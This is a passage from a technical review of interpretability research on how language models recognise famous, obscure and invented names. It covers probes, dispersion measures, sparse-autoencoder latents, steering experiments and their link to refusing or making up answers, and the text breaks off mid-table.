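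CREPE provides little evidence about nonexistent things, however, because Yu and colleagues classified only three of 50 sampled false premises as false assumptions of existence. In one, a user asked what was taking up the missing 70 gigabytes of a one-terabyte disk. Nothing was, because the disk's advertised and displayed capacities use different units.

### Invented countries

Wagner tested more directly whether the two abilities share a signal by writing ordinary factual questions about countries. Half were about invented countries, and half were the same kinds of question about prominent real ones. Wagner trained a probe on SelfAware and applied it to these questions without retraining, then did the same with a probe trained on the country questions and applied to SelfAware. The test used only Gemma 2 2B.

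| Training questions | Test questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SelfAware | Invented and real countries | 0.76 |
| Invented and real countries | SelfAware | 0.64 |

Both scores suggest that the signals for the two kinds of unanswerable questions partly overlap. Identical signals should give scores close to the 0.98 that Gemma's probe reached within SelfAware, and unrelated signals should give about 0.5, but both scores lie in between. Shared vocabulary probably doesn't explain the overlap, because questions about an invented country's basic facts have few words in common with questions about the meaning of life.

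The overlap need not reflect a general concept of answerability, though. SelfAware's answerable questions come from datasets full of named people and places, while many of its unanswerable ones name nobody. A probe trained on them may have partly learned to detect familiar names, which would also help it separate France from an invented country. This could also explain the lower score in the other direction, because a probe trained on countries may learn little except whether a country's name is familiar, which is not much use for philosophical questions.

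Results of this kind can also change with the model and the layer. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) found that the performance of answerability probes on Gemma 2 varied widely outside their training data. Kamiński and colleagues applied SelfAware probes to mathematics problems with missing information. The scores were near chance, from 0.46 to 0.57, but rose to between 0.77 and 0.80 in three of the six models after they removed the influence of wording. They conclude that it is still unresolved whether questions nobody can answer have a separate signal. They had no set of questions about invented names, so Wagner's result for countries remains unreplicated.

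Confidence separated invented from real countries with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.56 for separating answerable from unanswerable questions on SelfAware in the same model. By this measure, nonexistence is easier to detect than unknowability, although only the unknowable questions have wording that gives them away. On CREPE's false premises, Gemma's confidence was at chance.

One likely reason is that the questions call for different kinds of answer. A question about an invented country's capital needs a specific name, and a model with none stored has to spread its probability over many candidates. "What is a happy life?" has no definite answer, but a model can reply with familiar phrases that each have a high probability. Confidence depends on how much probability the model gives to particular words, so it can be high even when nobody can answer the question.

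The choice of answerable questions also affects the AUROC. Gemma answered only 28% of SelfAware's answerable questions correctly, and its confidence on the rest was about as low as on the unanswerable ones, which pulls the AUROC towards 0.5. But Gemma probably knows most basic facts about prominent countries, so a fairer comparison would use answerable questions that it gets right equally often in both tests.

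Invented countries are also unusually easy to detect, because there are only about two hundred real ones and a model will have read about all of them. In the formula for missing memories, *m* is therefore close to zero. Confidence might separate invented names from real ones far less well for novels or local musicians.

Finally, the test compares invented countries only with prominent ones, so it cannot separate nonexistence from obscurity. Another of Wagner's experiments contrasted well-known countries with real but less prominent ones, such as Nauru and the Comoros, in questions about capitals. A score built from sparse-autoencoder latents in Gemma 2 2B identified the less prominent countries with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.55 for the model's output uncertainty. Gemma's activations therefore differ for real countries that it may have learned little about. A probe that separates France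 from an invented country may be detecting the same difference, and it could wrongly flag Nauru as invented. Probes for familiar names test this possibility more directly.

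## Signals of unfamiliar names inside the model

To find out whether activations mark nonexistence or only unfamiliarity, a researcher needs to compare famous names, obscure real names, and invented names. Activations for the obscure real names should resemble those for the famous names if they mark nonexistence, or those for the invented names if they mark only unfamiliarity.

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) assembled such groups for Bielik, a family of Polish language models. They cover athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 known, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each domain. The known athletes include the footballer Robert Lewandowski, the obscure ones play in lower leagues, and the invented ones have plausible Polish names in the style of "Roman Lewandowicz". For each person, four models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters received this prompt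 in Polish: "Who is X? Answer in one sentence." Brzezinka recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, because activations at the name would have depended more on its spelling.

### Concentrated and spread-out activity

Brzezinka started from the idea that recalling a fact might strongly activate a few neurons, while making something up might spread activity over many. Let *a<sub>i</sub>* be the activation of neuron *i* inside one feed-forward block. The neuron's share of the block's activity is

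*p<sub>i</sub>* = *a<sub>i</sub>*² / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *a<sub>j</sub>*²

Two measures then describe how evenly the neurons share the activity:

inverse participation ratio = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>*²

entropy = −Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>* ln *p<sub>i</sub>*

Concentrated activity gives a high ratio and a low entropy. In a block of four neurons with activations of 3, 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 0.58 and the entropy is 0.84. If all four activations are equal, the ratio is 0.25 and the entropy is 1.39. Dividing 1 by the ratio gives the effective number of active neurons, which is 1.7 in the first case and 4 in the second. Real blocks have thousands of neurons, and a few of them respond strongly to almost any text, so Brzezinka first capped the largest 1% of activations.

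Unlike a probe, neither formula has weights to train. But Brzezinka used the labels to pick the layer and the measure that best separated the groups, and picking the best of many layers can give a high AUROC by luck. To estimate this effect, Brzezinka shuffled the labels 10,000 times and repeated the selection each time. The best AUROC stayed below about 0.71 in 95% of the shuffles, so 0.71 is a better standard for chance here than 0.5. The table gives the results for athletes.

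| Model | Known or invented | Known or obscure | Obscure or invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Bielik 7B | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Bielik 11B | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.81 |

Results look similar in the other domains. Across all four, the AUROC was 0.95 to 1.00 for separating known names from invented ones and 0.65 to 0.82 for separating obscure names from invented ones.

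### Obscure names look like invented ones

The measures separate known athletes from obscure ones at least as well as they separate known athletes from invented ones. A cutoff that separates Lewandowski from the invented "Lewandowicz" would therefore group nearly all the lower-league players with "Lewandowicz". We would expect this if the activations mark unfamiliarity. It also rules out odd spelling as the main explanation, since the known and obscure names are all real Polish names.

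The signal seems to depend on what a particular model has learned. Brzezinka repeated the test on two of Google's Gemma 4 models, which are not specialized in Polish. They separated known from invented names about as well as Bielik did for cities and writers, but less well for athletes and musicians, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.87. Many of those athletes and musicians are famous mainly in Poland, and the larger Gemma model described only 7 of the 42 known athletes correctly every time.

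The signal is also fairly general. In Bielik, a probe trained on one group of people, such as writers, separated known from invented names in another group with an AUROC of at least 0.985. Probes trained on cities did worse on people, with an AUROC of 0.64 in one case. Part of the drop came from the prompt, which asked "what" for cities but "who" for people. When Brzezinka used the same wording for both, a probe trained on writers worked almost perfectly on cities, though probes trained on cities still did worse on writers.

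The obscure and invented names differ somewhat inside the models. For the smallest model, the AUROC of 0.70 is no better than the best result from shuffled labels, but the two largest models clearly beat the shuffled-label results. Trained probes did better, at 0.82 to 0.91. Some of the difference may come from spelling or from how plausible a name sounds, and some from faint memories of the real names. The number of tokens in a name explains little, with an AUROC of 0.52 or 0.64 depending on the model. Brzezinka treats 0.70 to 0.82 as an upper limit on how much spelling and plausibility contribute to the difference between known and invented names.

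Part of the difference between real and invented names can appear before a model's first layer runs. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) lists six signals that distinguish them. One is the magnitude of a name token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the token), which is smaller for unknown names. Before the first layer, the model has only looked up this embedding, so it cannot have compared the full name with anything it has stored.

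Even the best of these probes, with an AUROC of 0.91, would be a poor test of existence. If its scores for invented and obscure names form two equally wide bell curves and the cutoff is halfway between them, it would flag 83% of the invented names and 17% of the obscure ones. If one in ten unfamiliar names is invented, about two-thirds of the flagged names would then belong to real people. Brzezinka suggests using the dispersion measures to decide when a model should search or abstain, which is reasonable whether a name is obscure or invented, but warns against using them to tell the two apart.

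Models' replies show the same confusion. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026), 36 models described thousands of people and things, and a judge counted a name as recognized only if the reply included a specific true fact that the prompt had not revealed. On average, at most 2% of the models passed this test for an invented person. Li and Shi also asked about all 103 medalists of China's 2009 National Olympiad in Informatics. Among the models, 6% recognized the median gold medalist, 3% the median silver medalist, and none the median bronze medalist, so this test cannot distinguish a typical bronze medalist from an invented person.

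Familiarity can also mislead in the other direction, since Elizabeth Bennet is a familiar name but not a real person. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) tests whether a model rates something as real, using 50 real entities, 49 fictional ones, including characters like her, and 47 made-up names. The researchers kept only entities that the model had already placed on the correct side of a 50% probability of being real, so the test cannot show how often models get this wrong. It does show that a model can rate some famous characters as unreal, which familiarity alone would not explain. A model can recall that Elizabeth Bennet is a character in *Pride and Prejudice*, a kind of fact it lacks for "Roman Lewandowicz".

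### Estimating knowledge before the answer

The Bielik study compares very famous names with very obscure ones, but most names lie somewhere in between. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, had already treated knowledge of a name as a matter of degree. Their probe, KEEN, predicts what share of questions about a name a model will answer correctly. They gave the model the text "This document describes" followed by each name, and took the activations at the name's last token from three layers about three-quarters of the way through the model. They rescaled these activations and averaged them into one list of numbers. They then trained the probe, which uses the same kind of formula as an answerability probe, to predict the share the model actually got right. For example, Pythia 12B correctly answered 67% of 12 questions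 about George Washington, so the target for that name was 0.67.

The set contained 3,472 names with about five questions each. On names left out of the probes' training, the KEEN predictions had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the share of questions answered correctly, depending on the model. Views of a name's Wikipedia page had a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.32, so the probes evidently picked up something about the particular model beyond how famous a name is. In a separate test, KEEN probes predicted how accurate a model's biographies of people would be, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.77. But a correlation of 0.6 accounts for only 36% of the variation, and Gottesman and Geva point out that you can't tell from a score of 55% for Napoleon which questions about him the model will get wrong.

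For each of 20 people or things, they also trained a model further on Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject. The share of correct answers about the chosen subject rose by 0.16 on average, and the KEEN score rose by 0.18. Accuracy on other subjects fell, but their KEEN scores hardly changed. Information about those other subjects may have remained in the activations even though the model had become worse at using it.

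Li and Shi got a different result by asking models which of two names they recognized better. A model's ranking correlated at about 0.6 with how many of the 36 models knew each name. Among names the model demonstrably knew, the ranking's correlation with the model's own record was about zero. Models almost never chose an invented name over one they knew, but this is again the easy comparison between known and invented names.

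### Recognizing a name without knowing the facts

A model can recognize Robert Lewandowski and still wrongly describe him as a world champion. Brzezinka had each Bielik model describe each known athlete five times and counted how many athletes it described correctly all five times. A strict judge and a lenient one graded the descriptions, and only the lenient one accepted omissions and cut-off sentences.

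| Model | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 6 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 16 of 42 | 2 of 42 |
| Bielik 7B | 24 of 42 | 10 of 42 |
| Bielik 11B | 33 of 42 | 19 of 42 |

The smallest model's activations separate known from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.95, yet the model reliably describes at most six of the known ones. Larger models give many more correct answers, but the familiarity signal has little room to improve because the comparison is so easy.

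Brzezinka then tested whether the dispersion measures could separate known athletes that a model described correctly from those it described incorrectly. Where both groups had at least eight athletes, the AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.78, which could be luck, given only 42 names and many layers to choose from. A trained probe reached 0.93 on the largest model but only 0.71 on the 7B model, below the 0.82 obtained after a single shuffle of the labels.

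Comparing a model's five answers with one another appeared to work better. Brzezinka grouped the answers by meaning and measured how widely they were spread over the groups, which predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. However, the test included the obscure and invented athletes, about whom nearly every answer was presumably wrong, so part of the method's success may come from detecting unfamiliar names. The result does not show that comparing answers works better on known athletes alone.

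The Bielik models almost never used the familiarity signal to refuse or hedge. Of 2,520 answers about athletes, including invented ones, two were refusals and one was hedged. Asking for a one-sentence answer, as the prompt did, may discourage abstention but doesn't prevent it. With the same prompts, Gemma 4 12B refused in all five attempts for 24 of the invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the known ones. It therefore abstained selectively, but slightly more often for real obscure athletes than for invented ones.

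### Errors that resemble recall

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's activations mainly show whether it is drawing on stored associations, which can also lead to wrong answers. A model that wrongly says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is relying on a real link between Obama and that city. If it says that Brenda Johnston, a little-known woman, was born in Portland, it may be supplying a likely American city without using any information about her.

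The researchers gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 unfinished statements based on facts in Wikidata. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked the attention that carries information from the name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the probabilities of the possible next tokens changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

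They then trained classifiers to separate each kind of error from correct answers, and also tried two simple scores. The table shows the AUROC for Llama.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the name | 0.48 | 0.87 |

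All five signals detect unassociated errors well, but none reliably detects associated errors, and the answer's probability does no better than guessing on them. For example, a model can be as confident in the false claim that Obama was born in Chicago as in a correct answer.

The sorting method produces some of this contrast. Cheang and colleagues chose the unassociated errors because the name had little influence on them, so it is unsurprising that attention to the name distinguishes them. The researchers acknowledge this and point out that disturbing the activations at the name or at the last token, which played no part in the sorting, had similar effects on correct answers and associated errors. The cutoff is also somewhat arbitrary, since plenty of correct answers must fall below their own average.

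Only 16% of Llama's errors were associated, so a detector that missed all of them could still catch most mistakes. The share was higher for more popular names. For the least popular names, 94% of all answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most popular, the figures were 34% and 14%, so about three in ten errors were associated and therefore hard to detect.

None of these statements was about an invented name. The results are still encouraging in one respect, because a model has nothing stored about invented people, so its made-up answers about them should mostly be unassociated errors. Invented names with familiar parts may be an exception. A model that describes "cholarine" as a disinfectant may be drawing on real associations with chlorine.

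The distinction also affects how well a model can learn to abstain. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors, while keeping its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. They then did the same with associated errors and tested both versions on new questions.

| Errors used in training | Refused: unassociated errors | Refused: associated errors |
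|---|---|---|
| Unassociated | 82% | 28% |
| Associated | 23.5% | 33% |

The first version also refused 29.5% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. It separated unassociated errors from correct answers with a d′ of 1.45. For associated errors d′ was −0.04, so it was no more likely to refuse these than questions it could answer.

### Awareness of single facts

Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*. They argue that activations show whether a model will recall a particular fact, even when it can recall only some facts about a name. Gemma 2 2B could recall some facts but not others for about half of the football players, films, cities and songs in their test. They gave the model unfinished statements such as "The director of the movie Inception is" and used a probe on the last token to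 predict whether it could recall the missing fact. The AUROC was 0.90 for both Gemma 2 2B and the larger Gemma 2 9B.

The two studies define success differently. Tamoyan and colleagues looked at where the correct tokens ranked among all possible next tokens. They labelled a fact "known" if more of its correct tokens were in the top 500 than in the bottom 30%, and "forgotten" if the reverse was true. If a model says that Obama was born in Chicago but ranks Honolulu second, Cheang and colleagues would count an error, but Tamoyan and colleagues would label the fact known. The known and forgotten labels also leave out facts whose correct tokens all rank in the middle, which probably makes the remaining cases easier to separate.

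The results are compatible because a probe can detect that a model has relevant information about Obama's birthplace without detecting whether the model will answer with the correct city. The signal also depends on the surrounding text. The probe's accuracy was 82% on the original statements, 76% when a question came before each statement, and 65% when other facts about the same name came first. The drop to 65% matters in conversations, where people often ask several questions about one person.

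The two studies suggest that models have some information about the limits of their knowledge. This information seems to be about what a model can retrieve, so it helps most with names the model has stored almost nothing about.

### Relations that produce an answer for any name

Models make up answers to some questions about invented names far more often than to others, which is surprising if unfamiliar names stand out so clearly. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, connect this difference with how models represent relations, such as the one between a landmark and its country.

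Let *s* be the activations for a landmark and *o* those for its country. A relation *r* is linear to the extent that one formula turns any *s* into the matching *o*:

*ô* = *W<sub>r</sub>s* + *b<sub>r</sub>*

Here *ô* is the predicted list for the country, and *W<sub>r</sub>* and *b<sub>r</sub>* are the same for every landmark. Lu and colleagues fitted the formula to three-quarters of the known pairs for each relation and tested it on the rest. Their score, Δcos, is the average of

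cos(*ô*, *o*) − cos(*s*, *o*)

where the cosine is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. A high score means that the formula brings the activations for a landmark much closer to those for its country. Other research supports the idea that models store facts partly in this form. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) found linear traces of the attributes of real names in all five models it examined.

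A formula like this returns a result for every input. If the activations for an invented landmark are close to the average for real ones, the result will be close to the average for countries, which may be enough to make some country a likely answer. When a relation doesn't fit one formula, the model can't produce an answer this way, because it has to have stored each pair separately. Lu and colleagues therefore expected more made-up answers for linear relations.

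The test used SyntHal, a set of 3,000 questions about invented names, with 200 for each of 15 relations. A check against Wikipedia and Wikidata flagged only five names as possible matches for real ones. In one example, the relation between a landmark and its country scored 0.94 for linearity, and a model placed the invented "Tedoso Hall" in the United States. The relation between a company and its chief executive scored 0.62. Models sometimes made up answers there too, naming "Golan Vekstein" as the head of the invented "Dalete Systems".

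Across the 15 relations, the correlation between linearity and the rate of made-up answers was 0.58 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.60 for Qwen 2.5 7B, 0.66 for Gemma 7B and 0.84 for Mistral 7B. Linearity accounts for between 34% and 70% of the variation in that rate among relations. The estimates are rough because there are so few relations, and the plausible range for Gemma runs from 0.19 to 0.95. Mistral Large, a much larger model with 123 billion parameters, had a correlation of 0.58.

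Wrong answers about real names fit the same account. The more linear the relation, the more often a wrong answer was of the right type, such as the wrong country when the answer should have been a country. Models were also correct more often on linear relations when they answered at all. The structure that may help a model learn where real landmarks are could also make it easier to give a location for a landmark that doesn't exist.

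A simpler explanation is that some questions have few possible answers. There are only seven continents, so a model can easily produce one, whereas almost any name could belong to a chief executive. Lu and colleagues controlled for this in six ways, and linearity remained a significant predictor in five. The exception was the control for the effective number of different answers, which is close to what the simpler explanation describes. They did not change any activations and fitted the formulas only to real names, so they have not shown that models use this shortcut for invented ones.

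The prompt's instructions also affect how often models make up answers. The main test told models to answer with a single short phrase, which favours guessing. When the prompt instead told them to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer, most models almost never made one up, regardless of which relation the question asked about.

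## How recognizing a name controls whether the model answers

A probe can distinguish the footballer Robert Lewandowski from an invented player even if the model never uses that difference. Steering and other interventions can show whether the model uses it. Most work on this builds on one of two studies. The earlier study found latents in Google's Gemma 2 models that respond to unrecognized names. The later study traced how a familiar name switches off the tendency of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to decline to answer.

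### Finding a signal for unrecognized names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, collected 34,734 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They gave Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B unfinished statements such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by" and compared the continuations with the Wikidata entries. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest. They acknowledge that this rule misclassifies some names, because a model can correctly guess facts about a film it has stored nothing about, or miss the few facts tested even though it has stored others.

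They then ran sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at the last token of each name. For every latent, they calculated the share of unknown names and the share of known names on which it was active. The difference is the latent's separation score:

*s*<sub>unknown</sub> = *f*<sub>unknown</sub> − *f*<sub>known</sub>

A latent that is active on 70% of unknown players and 10% of known ones scores 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 for detecting unknown names. Reversing the subtraction gives its score for detecting known names.

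A latent may do well on players and badly on songs. To find the most general one, Ferrando and colleagues took each latent's lowest score across the four types of name and chose the latent whose lowest score was highest:

unknown-entity latent = argmax<sub>*j*</sub> min<sub>*t*</sub> *s*<sub>unknown</sub>(*j*, *t*)

Here *j* runs over all latents in all layers and *t* over the four types. A latent with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 would rank below one that scores 0.5 on all four types. The selection excludes latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens, since those are not specific to names.

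In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The two top-scoring latents, one for known and one for unknown names, are in layers 13 and 15. The general latents may be in the middle because of how the model processes names. Each attention block contains several attention heads. Heads in early layers gather the parts of a name at its last token. Until then, "12 Angry Men" is mostly three separate words. Heads in later layers fetch facts from that token and carry them to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. A general recognition signal depends on the assembled name, and it can influence the fetching only if it arises first.

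"Unknown" in this study means "not recalled". Every name in the set has a Wikidata entry, so the unknown ones are mostly obscure real things, like Linton's novel. But the unknown-entity latent also responds to altered names such as "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", and latents of this kind were more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. Obscure, nonexistent and recent things therefore all activate this kind of latent, much as obscure and invented athletes looked alike inside Bielik.

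### Steering the signal

Ferrando and colleagues found the latents in the base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants, and used them to steer the chat versions. They multiplied a latent's direction by α and added it to the activations at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. With α between 400 and 550, the addition was about twice as large as the activations. They asked 100 questions about unknown names and counted how often the model declined to answer for lack of information.

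Steering with the unknown-entity latent made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every time for all four types of name. In one example, the model also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. Steering with the known-entity latent made it decline slightly less often, and it supplied facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had declined to discuss without steering. To measure the effect of steering this strongly in any direction, Ferrando and colleagues repeated the test with ten random latents at the same layer and strength. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

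They also removed the unknown-entity direction, *d*, from the model's weights. For every matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream, they subtracted the part that lies along *d*, a row of numbers scaled to length one:

*W*<sub>new</sub> = *W* − *Wd*<sup>T</sup>*d*

No block in the altered model can write along *d*, and the model declined far fewer questions. This is in some ways better evidence than the steering results, because the edit doesn't push the activations to extreme values.

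Recognition also affects how much a model retrieves. In Gemma 2 2B, two fact-retrieving attention heads, in layers 18 and 20, attend more to names the model recognizes. Steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced this attention even for known names, while steering with the known-entity latent increased it. A model that does not recognize a name may therefore retrieve less about it, in addition to being more inclined to decline to answer.

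The effect was smaller when Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B directly whether it was sure it knew a player or film. The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Steering with either latent shifted the balance between "yes" and "no" in the expected direction, but only slightly for unknown names.

Steering can make a model decline to answer, but it does not reliably make the model give the right reason. Leo Barnhorst was a real basketball player of the 1950s about whom Gemma 2 2B recalled nothing correctly. Without steering, it gave his birthplace as Berlin. With α at 200 or 300, it replied that it had no access to "real-time information, including personal details like birthplaces", although a birthplace never changes. With α at 400, it said that it could find no information about a player of that name, which is much closer to the truth. At 500, it called him a professional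 soccer player.

### A default that familiar names switch off

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku about an invented person called Michael Batkin. Given only the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball", but when asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it apologized and said it could find no definitive record of him.

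To trace the second reply, the researchers built a substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks out of 30 million features, which are similar to the latents of a sparse autoencoder. They could then graph which features activate or suppress others for a given prompt. The substitute is imperfect, so they tested the hypotheses from these graphs by changing the same features in the original model. They say the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published examples come from that quarter.

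The graphs for Batkin and the basketball player Michael Jordan suggest this mechanism:

1. The format of a chat activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the user asks. Declining is the default.
2. Any name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the name is Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known answer" features. Both groups suppress the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features.
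4. Other features, which favour naming a sport and basketball in particular, then determine the reply.

For Batkin, nothing carries out the third step. Features that favour naming a sport are still active, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them.

The table shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku began its reply when the researchers changed one group of features at a time. The strengths are multiples of the features' normal activation. The numbers come from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

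| Person | Features changed | Strength | Most likely start of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | – | "I", the start of a refusal (99.7%) |
| Batkin | Known answer | +5 | "Chess" (51%) |
| Batkin | Can't answer | −10 | "Chess" (39%) |
| Batkin | Unknown name | −20 | "Chess" (88%) |
| Jordan | None | – | "Basketball" (99.9%) |
| Jordan | Known answer | −20 | Words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" (91%) |
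| Jordan | Can't answer | +20 | "I", the start of a refusal (54%) |
| Jordan | Unknown name | +20 | "Basketball" (99%) |

Nothing connects Batkin with chess, so the "known answer" features seem to let the model answer but not determine what it says. Most of the other results also fit the proposed mechanism, but the last does not, since raising the "unknown name" features did not produce a refusal about Jordan at any strength that left the model working. This may be because the features specific to Jordan still suppress the "can't answer" features directly.

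Another reason for caution is that Lindsey and colleagues had to change features by many times their normal activation to get interesting effects. They conclude that they have identified only part of the mechanism.

### When a familiar author unlocks an answer

The same mechanism can explain some made-up answers. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a member of their team whose name is less familiar, the model said it could not confidently name one.

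When the model was asked about Batson, its "can't answer" features were active and its "known answer" features were not. With the "known answer" features raised to five times their normal strength, the model described Batson as a researcher but still gave no title. At fifteen times, it called him an American author and credited him with a made-up work, "The Batson Principle".

The question about Karpathy activated several "known answer" features without any intervention, though less than the question about Jordan did. These features suppressed the "can't answer" features, apparently because the model recognized his name. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper.

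The model evidently treated recognizing an author as evidence that it could name a paper. This is reasonable evidence, since models usually store more about names they have encountered often, but it is indirect because the question is about a paper rather than its author. The model did retain some knowledge of Karpathy's work. One of the replies printed with the experiments goes on to retract most of the claim and names "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which he did co-write. The model seems to have started answering before it had retrieved a suitable title.

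Lindsey and colleagues discuss whether mechanisms like this are a simple form of self-knowledge. They say it is unclear whether the model has any deeper awareness of what it knows or only makes a plausible guess based on who is named in the question.

A model can fail in the same way on a question about something nonexistent if the question contains a familiar name. For example, "What happens in Jane Austen's *Starlight Reverie*?" combines an invented title with a famous author. If recognizing Austen is enough to suppress the model's default of declining to answer, it may make up a plot, even though it would have declined if given the title alone. A test that uses only unfamiliar names would miss this failure.

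### Active signal or missing suppression

The Gemma 2 study describes an unfamiliar name as activating a latent, while the Claude 3.5 Haiku study describes it as leaving on features that are active by default for every name. Both descriptions predict the same pattern at the end of a name, with the feature active for "20 Angry Men" and inactive for "12 Angry Men". The separation score only compares how often a latent is active on familiar and unfamiliar names, so it cannot show whether unfamiliarity turns the latent on or familiarity turns it off. Gemma's unknown-entity latent could also be active by default. Lindsey and colleagues consider their results to support those of Ferrando and colleagues.

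Each method also misses something the other can detect. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku copies the original model's attention patterns and keeps them fixed, so its graphs cannot show recognition changing how much attention a name receives. Ferrando and colleagues measured that change directly, but they did not trace which features activate or suppress their latents.

The default also seems to depend on later training. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeated the Batkin and Jordan test on the base model with a similar set of features. The base model did not tend to decline. Its top answer was basketball for Jordan, with a probability of 72.8%, and golf for Batkin, with 12.1%. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly answered "Pickleball" without the chat format. Both the base and chat versions of Gemma can detect an unfamiliar name, but the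 base version responds by spreading probability over more answers.

If a model declines by default, a name it doesn't recognize is fairly safe, because the model doesn't have to detect that the name is unknown. The dangerous names are those it recognizes by mistake. *Localising recognition*, a post about the small, older model GPT-2 Small, shows how this can happen. It traces the recognition of two-word phrases such as "hot dog" and "George Bush" to one neuron in the first layer and an attention head that feeds it. If the two words match, the head attends almost entirely to the first. If they don't, as in "Shark car", its attention spreads over about five tokens. The neuron activates if the second word often ends a known phrase, the first word often begins one, and the head has matched them.

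The post then used these rules to list phrases that the model should recognize. The list includes "Tom Brady", "Chicago Tribune" and "Final Fantasy", but also "Pope Anna", "Samsung Davis" and "Magic Tesla". The head has too few dimensions to store exactly which pairs of words belong together, so some pairs match by accident. Few of these accidental pairs occur in real text, so training does little to correct them, but they may turn up in tests like *PhantomBench*, where many invented names recombine familiar parts. The accidental matches show one way an invented name can seem familiar to a model, though GPT-2 Small is far simpler than current models and the post does not test whether a false match changes a reply.

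### Doubts about single latents

Later studies have mostly confirmed that the signal exists, but their results count against the idea that one latent controls the reply. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino looked for the same pattern in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model trained to reason. The best latent, in a middle layer, separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.81. An ordinary probe reached 0.89, but the difference could be due to chance. Steering with the latent did not make the model better at declining the right questions.

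Vicentino then removed 200 latents at once. This had a much larger effect than removing 200 random ones, but it made the model's answers worse. On names labelled as known, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77%, and correct ones fell from 8% to none. The comparison with random latents shows that the intervention had a specific effect, but it doesn't show that the effect was useful or that the latents control abstention. The model may not have known these names well to begin with, since it answered only 8% correctly before the intervention.

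*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* reports a similar failure in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. One latent was active on 88% of invented names and on none of the real ones. Amplifying it by up to 50 times did not change how often the model declined to answer, but it spoiled two answers about real things. The latent is in layer 22, after the heads in layers 18 and 20 that fetch facts, so it may come too late to have much influence.

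Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reexamined the two latents that Ferrando and colleagues had chosen in Gemma 2 2B and reproduced the main results. The known-entity latent separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.87, and the unknown-entity latent did so with 0.75. Steering with the unknown-entity latent at α = 400 raised the abstention rate on 400 questions about unknown names from 33% to 79%.

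The steering had pushed the latent beyond every value it took without intervention, so Che and Li also tried setting it to about the 95th percentile of its natural values at the last token of the name. Abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting it to the extreme value used in the earlier steering, at the same token, raised abstention by 12 points. The model is therefore sensitive to the latent, but mostly at levels it never reaches in normal use.

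In another test, they copied values between matched questions about known and unknown names. Gemma abstained 27.7 percentage points more often on the questions about unknown names. To install this gap, they copied the value from the unknown-name question into the known-name question and measured how much of the gap appeared. To remove it, they copied the value the other way and measured how much disappeared. They tested the two latents and also directions built from the average difference between unknown and known names.

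| Signal | Model | Gap from installing | Gap lost by removing |
|---|---|---|---|
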